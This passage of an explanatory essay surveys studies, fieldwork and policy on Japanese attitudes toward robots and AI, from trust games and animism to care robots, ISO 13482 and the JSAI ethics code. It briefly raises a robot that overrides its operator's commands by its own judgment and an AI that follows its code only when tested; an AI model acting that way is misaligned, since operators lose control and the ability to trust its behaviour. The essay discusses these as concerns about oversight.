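The Implicit Association Test measures how closely people associate two things without asking them. Participants sort pictures and words as fast as they can using two keys. In the first round, they press one key for robots and bad words and the other for humans and good words. The second round swaps the pairings. Someone who finds it easier to pair robots with bad words will sort faster in the first round. The score is the difference between the two rounds' average response times, divided by how much that person's times vary.

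Diana and colleagues gave this test to 320 Dutch and Japanese people in two experiments. Scores could run from −2, a total preference for robots, to 2, a total preference for humans. The researchers counted scores between −0.15 and 0.15 as no preference and about 0.35 as a moderate one. The averages were 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, a slight preference for humans. The researchers expected this preference to be weaker in Japan. Japanese participants did score lower in the first experiment (0.19, against 0.33 for the Dutch), but they scored slightly higher in the second (0.29 against 0.25), and across the robot and avatar tests together nationality had no significant effect in either experiment. In the second experiment, each group saw human faces from the other country and still preferred humans.

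The Dutch had also been more negative on one part of the NARS in each experiment, but the overall difference in stated attitudes narrowly missed statistical significance both times. In the second experiment, the average total scores were almost identical (36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch).

Dutch participants who stated more negative attitudes also had a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. The correlations were close to zero among the Japanese participants, perhaps because they gave the answers they thought proper or because the questionnaire measures something different in Japan.

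The university staff in the "robot mania" study took two such tests, which used silhouettes to conceal the race of the people shown. In the first, Japanese and American men associated humans with pleasant words equally strongly (a score of 0.40 in both groups). The second test paired robots and humans with weapons and harmless objects. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, though the American men did so somewhat more strongly (0.23 against 0.15). Age made a bigger difference than nationality, as participants above the average age scored 0.26 and those below it 0.14.

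When asked directly, however, both groups said that people were more threatening than robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that participants thought robots were controllable and that the danger came mainly from how people might use them. They also warn against treating the implicit scores as what people "really" believe. Someone may link robots with weapons because of films, yet not think any actual robot is dangerous.

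### Animism and other explanations

Karpus and colleagues mention animism, the belief that spirits inhabit objects and natural things, as a possible explanation for the Japanese results in the Trust game, but they did not test it. They did ask participants how religious they were, and the difference between the countries remained about as large after they accounted for religiosity, age, gender and training in economics. This is only weak evidence against the animism explanation, since people can treat objects as having spirits without calling themselves religious.

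Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) measured animism in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*. Their second experiment had 153 participants from South Korea and Japan and 160 from Germany and the United States. Participants rated their agreement with animist statements, such as that a spirit lives in the sea. They then looked at thirteen everyday scenes with a humanoid robot and rated how well each scene fitted mechanical descriptions, such as that the robot was scanning its surroundings, and mental ones, such as that it was interested in some objects. They also placed the robot on a line between pictures of a machine and a human being.

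The East Asian participants were more animistic, but the difference accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores. More animistic Westerners saw the robot as closer to human, while more animistic East Asians were more inclined to describe it in mental terms but did not see it as any more human. The two groups could therefore mean different things by the same answer when asked whether a robot has a mind, since Westerners may consider how human it is and East Asians may consider whether it can think and feel.

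Spatola and colleagues had only 54 Japanese participants and analysed them together with the Koreans, so their results may not hold for Japan alone. They also asked what people thought about a robot in a picture, not how they would treat one. To test the animism explanation properly, researchers would need to measure animism in the people who play the Trust game and see whether those with stronger animistic beliefs share more.

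MacDorman and colleagues interviewed some robotics researchers in Japan, who commonly gave Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots. None of the researchers admitted to believing in animism, and their own views on robot consciousness were closer to functionalism.

Other explanations do not depend on special beliefs about machines. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, even with an artificial partner, or may be more likely to imagine a person who profits from the AI's earnings. The AI's points went to nobody, but the researchers did not emphasise this to participants. Earlier studies had found that people share more with a computer when they know that another person will receive its winnings.

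Some of the guilt in Japan may also be due to the translation. In English, participants read that the AI was being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", similarly to people. The Japanese version uses *ki ni suru*, which is closer to "mind" or "care about", and says that the AI does this just as humans do. A partner that cares whether it wins is harder to cheat without feeling guilty. The Japanese version also states as a fact that the AI is aware of the bonuses each side could earn, whereas the English gives this as an example of what the developers were aiming for. The researchers checked the meaning by translating key passages back with Google Translate, which could easily miss such a shift in tone.

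The comparison also has more ordinary weaknesses. The researchers collected the American data separately and earlier. All participants were recruited online, and of the 1,163 people who logged in to the Japanese experiment, only 600 finished it. As Karpus and colleagues acknowledge, "culture" in the study means only the country where participants live, so the cause could also be language, economic conditions or another difference between the two countries. The result does not necessarily extend to East Asia as a whole, since Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers.

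### Chatbots since 2021

The Japanese participants in the Trust game played more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had talked with a capable AI. Research on chatbots has since found some differences between East Asians and Westerners, mostly in what people expect to feel. In the first of two studies in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) asked 675 university students to imagine a conversation with a chatbot. Relative to a conversation with a person, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy it more than students with a European background did. The students with an East Asian background were also less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with a chatbot.

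According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, the students were in Canada, and those of East Asian background born abroad expected to enjoy the conversation more than those born in Canada. This suggests upbringing matters, though the two groups may also have had different experience with chatbots. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults viewed conversations between people and chatbots more positively than American adults did. East Asian participants were also more inclined to see human qualities in AI, which the researchers think helps explain the difference.

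These answers still concern imagined situations, but experiments with real choices have begun to use language models as partners. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners described as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. The study compared men with women but did not compare countries. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies repeated games, in which players can learn from a partner's earlier moves. Nobody appears to have repeated the Japanese and American Trust game with a language model, and the results could well change. A partner that can plead, explain itself or complain of unfair treatment might make Americans feel guiltier, and might also make people in both countries more suspicious.

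### Consideration, belief and trust

People can treat a machine considerately without believing that it is conscious. Karpus and colleagues did not ask participants whether the AI could feel anything. Participants might share points with the AI out of habit, because taking them all seems unfair, or for the sake of an imagined programmer. To find out whether belief in machine feelings matters, researchers would have to ask about it separately and check whether it predicts who shares.

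Considerate treatment is also a poor guide to whether people think a machine is safe. The Japanese second players expected less cooperation from the AI than the Americans did, yet treated it better. If researchers had measured only the first player's choice, they would have found almost equal trust in AI in the two countries. A Japanese first player betrayed by the AI lost only the 30 points, worth ¥60, that they could have had by stopping, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would trust an AI to run a hospital or a power grid.

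## Fieldwork and history on claims about Japanese culture

Surveys and experiments can show whether people in Japan treat machines differently, but so far they have not shown why. Many Japanese roboticists say that people who grow up with the idea that trees and tools have spirits find it natural to live with robots. Historians and social scientists have studied where this explanation comes from, what researchers use it for, and what people do with robots once they have them.

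### From spirits in tools to robots at home

Naho Kitano (2006), in *‘Rinri’*, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Kitano was then at Waseda University and took part in several government robot projects. The reasoning has six steps:

1. In beliefs connected with Shinto, the sun, mountains and trees have spirits.
2. People extended the belief to tools. A tool gained its spirit when someone began to use it, and owners often marked it with their name and the date.
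3. People still act on the belief. They take broken tools to a temple or shrine for burning, and some take their car to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents.
4. A robot that serves one owner closely for many years is therefore likely to seem to have a spirit too.
5. *Rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, literally means a reasonable way of keeping order among people. Duties follow from a person's place in a set of relationships, and a robot can gain a place there through its owner.
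6. If the owner treats the robot properly, the robot should respect the owner and behave ethically, so society can accept it.

The first three steps describe real customs, although Kitano admits that marking tools is less common now. The account of how tools acquire spirits comes from a 1985 book by Mitsukuni Yoshida, published by the car maker Mazda. Kitano's robot example also involves a company, Tmsuk, which took its humanoid Kiyomori to a shrine in December 2005 to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success. A company can do this without anyone there believing that the robot has a spirit, just as people can break a bottle on a new ship without believing that the ship is aware of it.

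Kitano's argument lacks evidence from the fourth step on. Kitano offers no survey or test to show that people who believe in the spirits of tools accept robots more readily, and assumes that Japan accepts robots before explaining why. The surveys do not support that assumption well. Ikari and colleagues also found that Japanese people were no more inclined than Americans to treat objects as if they were alive.

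The sixth step is the weakest, because it infers how a robot will behave from how people treat it, and even a car with a devoted owner can have bad brakes. Kitano also distinguishes the spirit of a tool, which depends on its owner, from the independent minds of robots in Western science fiction. The argument might then apply to a household robot that does what its owner wants, but it hardly applies to a machine that pursues its own goals. Kitano reports hardly ever discussing ethics in the government projects, and doesn't think this is bad, because expecting robots to be safe and harmonious encourages people to improve them. Anyone who worries about alignment would want to know what happens if that expectation is wrong.

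Atsuo Takanishi, a Waseda roboticist whose laboratory helped develop Kiyomori, is less confident about the effects of robots, writing in an essay that nobody knows what will happen when they enter cities and homes. The essay recalls the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo in 2004, and describes a clash between Europeans who argued for robot ethics, Americans who used robots for military purposes, and Japanese who concentrated on humanoids. But the delegates at one symposium are a small sample of three research communities, and their differences could have come from who funded their work.

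Takanishi has also offered a cultural explanation to Selma Šabanović, who studies human-robot interaction at Indiana University. He told her that Japanese people treat everything "as if it has a soul inside", and linked this to their using the left side of the brain to recognise natural sounds and to the many Japanese words that imitate sounds. The claim about the brain resembles a disputed theory from the 1970s. Even if the claim were correct, researchers would still need evidence that hearing insects with the left side of the brain makes people kinder to robots.

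### How researchers use culture

Šabanović spent four months in 2005 at AIST, a national research institute in Tsukuba, and interviewed 25 researchers at 16 other laboratories. The main examples in Šabanović's *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014) are a robot seal, a dancing humanoid and research on robots with feelings.

PARO is a robot seal that care homes use much as they would use a therapy animal. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, presents it as a continuation of the crafts of his home town, Nanto. Each PARO comes with a birth certificate that gives Nanto as its birthplace, and workers trim its fur by hand in a factory there, on the site of an old silk mill. The certificate omits that Shibata developed PARO from 1993 onward at AIST, MIT and the University of Zurich, and that companies around the world supply its parts.

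The humanoid HRP-2 performed a folk dance, officially to preserve the dance in case no people were left to carry it on. Its builders also had a practical reason. They had spent two years making the robot and then six years failing to find a commercial use for it, and dancing was a manageable first test of its software. A group of country hotels then offered to buy HRP-2 as an attraction.

Popular culture did affect the design of HRP-2. The engineers had grown up with several kinds of fictional robot, and technical constraints helped decide which one they used. The team considered modelling HRP-2 on Astro Boy but feared that people would object to putting a boy to work. More importantly, his slim, round body had no room for the parts, and the company building the robot had experience only with external frames. The team hired Yutaka Izubuchi, an artist who had worked on *Patlabor*, an animated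 series about robots that do construction and police work.

The third example is *kansei* robotics at Waseda, which tries to give robots sensibility and a subjective view of the world. The researchers call the part of the robot that does this its *kokoro* function. One professor recalled a European at an AI conference telling him that he was wrong to think of the mind as *kokoro*. The professor attributed the disagreement to animism, which he thought made it easy for people in Japan, Korea and China to imagine a mind in a stone. Šabanović points out that such accounts omit emotional robots built elsewhere, such as Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet in the United States. Kismet had simulated emotional drives that governed its behaviour, and including it would have weakened the contrast between East and West.

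Šabanović concludes that researchers repeatedly "assemble" culture and technology. They pick a tradition, adapt it to suit a robot, and present the robot as the tradition's next stage. This makes an unfamiliar product seem safe and gives Japanese robotics a distinct place in international science. The interviews were in English, and the researchers knew that Šabanović was comparing Japan with the United States, so they may have talked about culture more than usual. But Šabanović did not ask about culture, and found the same themes in publications and daily laboratory work. The study is good evidence that roboticists use culture to promote their work, though they may still believe what they say.

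Some roboticists argue for their machines without referring to Japan. Ishiguro, for example, defends androids on the grounds that people find it easiest to deal with something humanlike, an argument that would apply equally in other countries.

### A national history of robots

The cultural argument often traces modern robots to *karakuri*, mechanical dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867) that served tea and performed tricks. This connection is fairly recent. Šabanović cites Cosima Wagner's finding that *karakuri* had fallen into relative obscurity, and Kenji Ito's finding that they resurfaced in the 1960s as evidence against the claim that Japan owed its technology to foreign inventions. In the 1930s, popular pictures in Japan had shown robots as threatening machines from abroad.

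Mateja Kovacic (2018) traces in more detail how this national history was made. According to Gray's summary, companies and the government produced a national robot culture by talking about *monozukuri*, the Japanese art of making things, and by giving robots a cultural ancestry. Historical work like this can show that a supposedly ancient connection is modern and identify who promoted it. It is less useful for finding out how many people believe the story or whether believing it makes them like robots.

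The threatening robots of the 1930s are hard to reconcile with the view that ancient belief led directly to modern affection for robots. But friendly robots also existed before post-war publicity, since Nishimura built Gakutensoku in 1928. Friendly and frightening images of robots therefore appeared in Japan within a few years of each other, and later writers chose to remember the friendly ones.

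### Family, women and immigration

Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist who has spent years among Japanese roboticists and officials, looks to politics for the explanation. In The American Interest in 2010, she began with Japan's ageing population. More than 21 per cent of people were over 65, and the share was likely to pass 40 per cent by 2050. By one estimate, Japan would need over 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its workforce at the 1995 level, but politicians preferred robots to immigration.

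In 2007 the Japanese government published Innovation 25, a plan for life in 2025 that set aside $26 billion over ten years to promote robot technology. The plan's supporters expected household robots to take over chores and help look after children and elderly relatives, freeing women to have more babies. Robertson points out that the government could instead have made it easier for women to work. The share of women in the labour force was 55 per cent in 1965 and 49 per cent in 2006. On her account, advanced robots were supposed to preserve the old-fashioned family, with the wife at home, and a country with few foreigners.

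This explains better than animism does why the state paid for robots, because the plan set out its aims. It also fits the views of some roboticists. One told Šabanović that bringing in people from other countries "makes people nervous" and that this was one reason robots had succeeded in Japan.

The evidence is weaker for Robertson's claim that many Japanese people, especially the elderly, would rather have robots than foreign workers. She relies partly on surveys from the economy ministry, which was promoting the robot industry, and in later work she warned that such surveys can manipulate opinion. James Wright's 2019 article *Robots vs Migrants?*, based on fieldwork in a Japanese care home, reports that many roboticists thought foreign carers would be hard to integrate, but that the home's staff and residents shared this view much less.

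In the same article, Robertson also treats culture as a cause. She names Shinto as the main cultural reason Japanese people see robots as benign, and describes robots as living things within the Shinto universe. She gives less evidence for this than for her account of family policy. She also repeats a forecast that every Japanese household was likely to own a robot by 2016, which shows that even a critic could accept the industry's expectations.

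### A felt sense of life

Two other anthropologists, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, think scholars have put too much effort into exposing what roboticists say and too little into learning from it. In their studies of engineers who build emotional robots, they treat the engineers as theorists. They have also studied soft companion robots that people hold and stroke, an android that represents a Buddhist bodhisattva, and funerals that priests conduct for broken AIBO robot dogs.

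According to Gray, whose thesis builds on Katsuno and White's work, the engineers insist that "they feel that robots feel". They describe *seimeikan*, a sense of life that develops between a person and a robot as the person names it, looks after it and sometimes mourns it. Katsuno and White argue that this fits neither of the usual explanations, animism and projection. An animist would believe that the robot contains a spirit, and someone projecting feelings onto it would be making a mistake. The LOVOT owner who felt that his robot had a heart, and knew that a computer had made that heart, seems to have had this experience without being confused about what the robot was.

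Sony's engineers deliberately designed their robot dog AIBO to seem alive. When they planned it in the early 1990s, they rewrote Asimov's laws of robotics. They kept the rule against harming people but replaced obedience with affection, and allowed the robot to say "nasty things" to its owner now and then. A dog that always obeyed would have seemed less alive. This unpredictability works well in a toy that can't do much damage, but it would make a more capable machine harder to control.

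*Seimeikan* is a useful idea because it describes a response to robots that doesn't depend on believing they are alive. Katsuno and White also see the emphasis on *kokoro* in Japanese engineering as political, a way of marking Japan's difference from the West. Šabanović reaches a similar conclusion.

But a good description of an experience doesn't explain why people have it or show that it is more common in Japan. Šabanović also cites Wagner's argument that people in many countries treat advanced machines as if they were alive. Katsuno and White study settings where attachment is likely, such as a robot's funeral, which owners who had lost interest in their AIBO would not attend.

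### Robot-friendly shops

In 2025, Gray extended this approach to people who are preparing places for robots in public life. Robot Friendly, a volunteer project that began in 2020, gives businesses a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots inside. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with the humanoid Pepper since 2014. More than sixty ambassadors now recruit cafés, hotels and shops.

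Gray sees the project as a sign of readiness to live with artificial beings, and for its members it is. But the stickers exist because owners did not know whether they would be welcome. The ambassador Gray interviewed, who was also the LOVOT owner, said robot owners had met with disapproval in some shops. He would not have needed to persuade shopkeepers if Japanese culture made people accept robots automatically.

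The same man feared that people might be "conquered" by humanoids in the future, because these robots were capable and acted on their own. His LOVOT reassured him because it could not manage without him. So even a devoted robot owner in Japan can worry about losing control of more powerful machines.

At the Osaka Expo in September 2025, Robot Friendly presented a replacement for Asimov's laws. Ota and Rikiya Yamamoto had studied 104 situations involving robots in public places, such as entering a café or travelling by train, and looked for patterns in what everyone involved should do. They arrived at three promises: people and robots should respect each other, act together as members of society, and learn and grow together. Gray welcomes the change from commands to mutual promises. The promises suit a companion robot that can hardly hurt anybody, but they don't settle what to do when a robot's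 goals conflict with those of the people around it, or who may switch the robot off.

### A laboratory and a pavilion

At Waseda's AIREC laboratory, Gray interviewed researchers who hope to put a robot in every home by 2050 and who imagine it as "a very gentle creature". They are experimenting with self-healing skin and artificial blood platelets that could repair small injuries. Gray argues that people would be inclined to care for such a robot, because a body that can be hurt and recover seems more like a living thing than a machine that breaks. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has such a robot at home yet.

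The researchers attributed their openness to robots to comics and a feeling that things have *tamashii*, or spirit, but they also gave practical reasons. One said that Japan could either raise its birth rate quickly, admit many more immigrants or adopt robots. Robertson described almost the same choice fifteen years earlier, and neither version includes women's employment.

The head of a humanoid software company told Gray that robot researchers everywhere build robots to understand people, an explanation that isn't specific to Japan. He also thought that current AI systems "must be very bored" because they perceive so little of the physical world. Gray takes this remark literally and interprets it as implying that creators have a duty towards what they create. The remark shows that one executive is willing to speak of AI systems as if they had experiences, but he gave no evidence that they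 do.

Ishiguro's pavilion at Expo 2025, *Future of Life*, presented the cultural story to a world audience. Its first zone led from *haniwa*, clay figures that people placed around burial mounds about 1,500 years ago, to modern androids. The second showed ordinary life with robots in 2075. The third, *Mahoroba*, named after an old word for an ideal land, imagined beings a thousand years from now who have left biology behind. Gray reads the sequence as an alternative to Western stories of disruption, but acknowledges that roboticists routinely construct such ancestries. Engineers did not learn to build androids from *haniwa*, though both look like people. The exhibition is also in some tension with Ishiguro's usual case for androids, which doesn't depend on Japanese history.

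Gray contrasts a Japanese vision of people living alongside robots with a Western vision of robots replacing people. The Western side of the contrast relies heavily on Gray's job controlling robots remotely for 1X, a humanoid robot company. Because 1X has products to sell, it is a poor match for the Japanese examples of a robot owners' club and an exhibition about the distant future. A Japanese manufacturer would be a fairer comparison. Gray accepts that a Japanese researcher might see a less sharp contrast and that the three sites do not represent Japanese robotics as a whole.

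### Care robots at work

In Jason Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist Wright says he spent three months of fieldwork with engineers at AIST who were running a large care robot project, then seven months at a care home he calls Sakura. He says the home had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a significant physical disability. During his stay, the home tried PARO, Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug.

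The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though more than 80 per cent of them had back pain and they still lifted residents by hand. They told Wright that they wanted to care with their own hands and that it was disrespectful to move an old person "like a piece of luggage". Someone also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, and Wright told Danely that this took the place of skilled work such as talking with residents.

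The staff did not object to technology in general. They used iPads for their records, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted to do. Sakura was not unusual. Managers and staff at several other homes, and people from robot companies, gave Wright substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using care robots within a few months.

Danely interviewed people caring for elderly relatives in Japan, and they talked about touch and closeness but never brought up robots. One could use these interviews and the staff's objections to Hug to argue that Japanese culture makes people reject care robots. That argument would be about as convincing as the argument that Japanese culture makes people accept them. Workload may explain more than either argument does. Wright cites a study of Danish care homes where staff rejected a Japanese remote-controlled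 robot because it took extra time.

*Staging the Robot* (De Togni, 2024) describes the laboratories that develop such robots. Over fourteen months in Japan and Britain, De Togni interviewed thirty robotics engineers in each country and twenty users in total, and spent forty weeks observing laboratories and care facilities. At one Japanese university, engineers were teaching a large humanoid to cook and fold clothes. They let De Togni control its arm with sensor bracelets, but only slowly and from at least two metres away, while they watched from another room. One engineer explained that the robot was strong enough to be dangerous and could also break very easily.

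Heads of laboratories publicly promised that care robots would soon transform society, but in 2022 and 2023 most of the engineers told De Togni that they did not expect safe, reliable ones in their lifetimes. AI has improved so much since then that they might answer differently now. The pressure to exaggerate did not depend on the technology, though. After a British roboticist gave a talk in Japan about the limits of robots, a laboratory head in the audience asked how they could keep up "the hype".

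De Togni also looked for workshops in which future users helped to design the robots. Such workshops were rare in Britain and almost non-existent in the Japanese laboratories, where one researcher burst out laughing when asked about them. British funding bodies increasingly encourage researchers to involve the public, whereas the Japanese researchers said their superiors gave them no incentive to do so. This difference has an ordinary institutional explanation, and a funding agency could change the incentives.

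Other research suggests that robots can be useful in care. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports that nursing homes used robots to reduce the burden on staff and monitor residents, and gave more tasks to non-regular employees. A monitoring device may fit into a working day more easily than Hug did, and homes that keep their robots may differ from those that give them up. In both accounts, robots did not replace carers, but Stanford APARC describes flexible jobs that could reduce stress, while Wright expects care work to become less secure and less valued. In *People Supporting Robots Supporting People*, Bender reports from fieldwork among Japanese care professionals that the robots need a good deal of human help to function.

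### Causes and missing voices

Interviews can show the reasons people give for their actions, and observation can show whether they act on those reasons. Wright's explanation of why the staff rejected Hug is convincing because he watched them work before and after the robot arrived and asked them about it. An AIREC researcher's statement that Shinto shaped his attitude to robots is weaker evidence, because he can't observe how he would have felt without Shinto.

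Fieldworkers could better test whether culture affects robot use by following the same robot in similar care homes in Japan and another country. They would record how often people used it, how much work it created and who had chosen it, and ask separately about religion and animism. If Japanese staff kept using it longer despite the same workload, and those with animist beliefs used it most, the results would support the cultural argument. The existing studies were not designed to test this.

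Claims about Japanese culture also leave out many of the people most affected. Gray names older people who receive robot care, workers whose jobs robots may change, and critics of the idea of living with robots. Most of the engineers De Togni interviewed were able-bodied men at prestigious institutions. In *Touch Future x ROBOT*, Berthin discusses robot research alongside the Japanese disability movement, which campaigns for independent living and barrier-free surroundings. A disabled person may prefer a lift at the station to a robot at home. Migrant carers appear in these debates mainly as the alternative to robots, though they could say a great deal about working with robots.

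The fieldwork also concerns physical robots, most of them slow, fragile or designed to be cute. None of these researchers set out to study Japanese engineers who build large language models, or people who have let an AI system make important decisions for them. Their findings are therefore a poor basis for claims about how Japan as a whole regards powerful AI.

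## Ethics codes, safety standards and laws in Japan

Japanese professional societies, standards experts and ministries have written about the dangers of robots and AI for more than twenty years. Their documents are a better guide to what Japan expects of developers than interviews with engineers, but they can't show whether anyone follows them. The documents differ on what the dangers are, who should deal with them, and whether a machine is only a tool.

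### Two meetings in 2004

The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004. In Takanishi's account, a European speaker who studied the digital divide for the United Nations warned that home robots would increase inequality, and opposed using robot technology in weapons. The Americans answered that such weapons already existed. Some cruisers had a system that, once switched on, fired at incoming missiles without further human involvement. The American researchers said they could not sign the declaration the Europeans wanted.

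The Japanese side argued that robot technology was in its earliest days, so it was too soon to discuss harm to people or moral problems. They said researchers should first find useful applications, because without them no market would develop.

They had a point, since Takanishi mentions that even later robots needed reconfiguring when someone replaced a wooden floor with carpet. His account is one roboticist's recollection, published seven years later. But waiting can make a technology harder to change, as David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it.

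A few weeks after Sanremo, on 25 February 2004, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka issued the World Robot Declaration. They expected the next generation of robots to be partners that coexist with people, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The rest of the declaration is about creating a market through special testing zones, purchases by public bodies, and standards that would help the public accept robots. It treats safety mainly as a condition for selling robots and gives their makers no specific duties.

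### Servants, buddies and androids

In a chapter of Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014), Kohji Ishihara, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, connects the ethics of robots with the reasons for building them. Ishihara argues that Japanese humanoid research has used the constructive approach, which the chapter calls synthetic, from the beginning. In 1968, Mori wrote that researchers could not understand humans through analysis alone and had to make them. At General Electric, by contrast, Ralph Mosher wanted machines that extended human strength while people supplied the judgement.

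For Ishihara, the ethical questions arise from what researchers who build in order to understand choose to reproduce. Those who want to extend one human capability should build servants or enhancers under human control. Those interested in human interaction will want "buddies" that communicate with people, and those who want to reproduce humanity as a whole will want androids that nobody can tell from people. A servant raises the question of who is responsible for an accident, while an android may also unsettle people's idea of what a human being is.

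Ishihara stresses that Japanese roboticists have not agreed on whether to build robots as buddies or as slaves. Mori distinguished the two in a 1968 article and said that the buddies people saw in comics and exhibitions "are not our goal". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Japanese engineers have always wanted robot friends.

Susumu Tachi, another roboticist, went further in 2002 and argued against autonomous robots with a will and emotions of their own. Tachi proposed three requirements:

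- "Safety intelligence" would let a robot work out where people are, predict what would happen if it carried out its operator's command, and refuse if the result would be dangerous.
- "Non-anonymity" would make it clear which person is operating the robot.
- The robot should be its user's *bunshin*, a shadow or second self, rather than an independent other.

These proposals are closer to the alignment debate than most Japanese writing on robots of that time, because Tachi cared most about keeping people in control. They also have a problem that alignment researchers would recognise. A robot that refuses dangerous commands is not quite a shadow of its operator, because it has to judge for itself what is dangerous. If it judges badly, the operator may be unable to make it act in an emergency.

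Ishihara separated whether robots can have minds from whether they should, and expected social and ethical restrictions to prevent anyone from building a robot with a mind indistinguishable from a human one. But such restrictions would work only if engineers knew which designs would produce a mind, and the Japanese theories of robot consciousness conflict on this point. Ishihara also followed Ishiguro in thinking that robots with human-level abilities were unlikely to appear soon, so the ethical issues were not urgent. The Japanese position at Sanremo ten years earlier was similar.

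### Engineering a safe care robot

Engineers thought physical injury was already worth addressing. Factories had protected workers from industrial robots mainly with fences, but a fence can't separate a patient from a robot that helps them out of bed. In February 2014 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, devices that physically assist the body, and robots that carry people. It does not cover toys, medical devices, or industrial and military robots.

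The standard applies the usual method of machine safety to robots that touch people. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot takes meals round a care home at 0.8 metres per second. Its designers would work through four steps:

1. They identify the hazards. One is that a frail resident steps out of a doorway and the robot knocks her over.
2. They estimate the risk from the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed to it, and their chance of avoiding it. A fall could break her hip, residents use the corridor all day, and she can't jump aside, so the risk is high.
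3. They reduce the risk in a fixed order, starting with the design. Slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second cuts its energy of motion from about 19 joules to under 3. Next they add protection, such as a sensor that stops the robot when someone comes near. Warnings and staff training come last, for the risk that remains.
4. They verify the result by calculation and testing. If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about half a metre to stop at the original speed and about 10 centimetres at the lower one. They would test this with a full tray, a wet floor, a resident using a walking frame and a faulty sensor, and return to the design if the robot failed.

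The resident now relies on the sensor to prevent a broken hip, so it also has to be reliable. Related standards grade such safety functions from *a* to *e*. Grade *d*, for example, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

ISO 13482 also covers mental stress and harm from incorrect autonomous decisions. Designers can make the robot's decisions more reliable or limit the damage a wrong decision can do. Limiting the damage works even if nobody knows why the robot made the mistake. The standard does not depend on whether the robot has *kokoro*, since a robot with feelings could cause the same physical injuries.

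The method depends on predicting what the robot will do. This is reasonable for a meal trolley, but a robot that keeps learning may behave differently a month after its tests, creating hazards its designers could not have listed.

Japan had a large part in this standard, contributing test methods and evidence. From 2009 to 2013 NEDO, the government's agency for developing industrial technology, ran a project to bring robots for daily life to market. The project involved AIST and a safety centre, opened in Tsukuba in 2010, that tested how robots collided, tipped over and wore out. Japanese delegates took the results to the international working group that wrote the standard, under a convenor from outside Japan. Japanese products were among the first to be certified, including Cyberdyne's HAL, a powered suit that helps people move, and Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair.

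### A code that addresses AI

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, set up an ethics committee in 2014. Its members included Ema and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase as well as computer scientists. At the start of that year, critics had called the society's journal sexist for a cover that showed a female household robot with a broom.

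The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) adopted its ethical guidelines in February 2017. Under the first eight articles, members should contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, keep systems secure, act with integrity, take responsibility for their work, and communicate with society. The ninth article applies to AI itself, which must abide by the same guidelines as JSAI's members to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

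Unlike the English, the Japanese text requires that AI *be able* to comply, which makes the article read more like an entry condition than an order to existing software. A program can't join a professional society or feel bound by its code, so both versions leave it unclear who has broken the rule if an AI violates somebody's privacy, and a developer might try to blame the system. "Quasi-member" also suggests a social standing that the guidelines don't explain, since members of a society usually have rights as well as duties.

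The ninth article makes more sense as an instruction to designers. The other eight tell researchers how to behave, but a researcher can behave impeccably and still release a system that treats people unfairly. The ninth requires the system to meet the standard too. It would also apply when AI systems build other AI systems and no member of JSAI has chosen the details. Unlike Asada's hypothesis, it doesn't require the machine to feel anything. But it gives no method for producing or checking compliance, which is the difficult part of alignment.

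On 7 April 2026 the Cabinet Office presented a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) ("Directions for strengthening AISI"), which proposes new guidelines for AI agents and robots. According to a note in the plan, officials were also considering guidelines that an AI could read, similar to the code for machines that had seemed fanciful in 2017. The note gives "Constitutional AI" as an example. In this method, which the American company Anthropic developed, a model learns to judge and revise its answers by a written list of principles. Developers can now train a system on an ethical code, but they still have to find out whether it follows the code when nobody is testing it.

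### Human-centred principles and the Moonshot goals

The government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, adopted on 29 March 2019, give machines a lower status than JSAI did, treating AI as a tool and placing responsibility on governments, developers and companies. They are based on human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and set out seven principles on human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. Under the principles, people should use AI to extend their abilities, without depending on it too much or letting others use it to control them.

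The Moonshot programme has more ambitious aims for machines. In January 2020 the government set the programme's research goals for 2050, two of which concern robots most directly. Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time", largely through avatars, which are robots or on-screen figures controlled remotely by a person. The target for 2030 is for one person to operate at least ten avatars on a task as quickly and accurately as one avatar. Ishiguro and Kanai have both led projects under this goal.

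An avatar with one operator is close to Tachi's shadow, since a person makes the decisions and can take the blame. With ten avatars, the operator has on average six minutes an hour for each, so the avatars must act on their own most of the time. The operator may still be legally responsible for what the avatars do but will often not be watching them.

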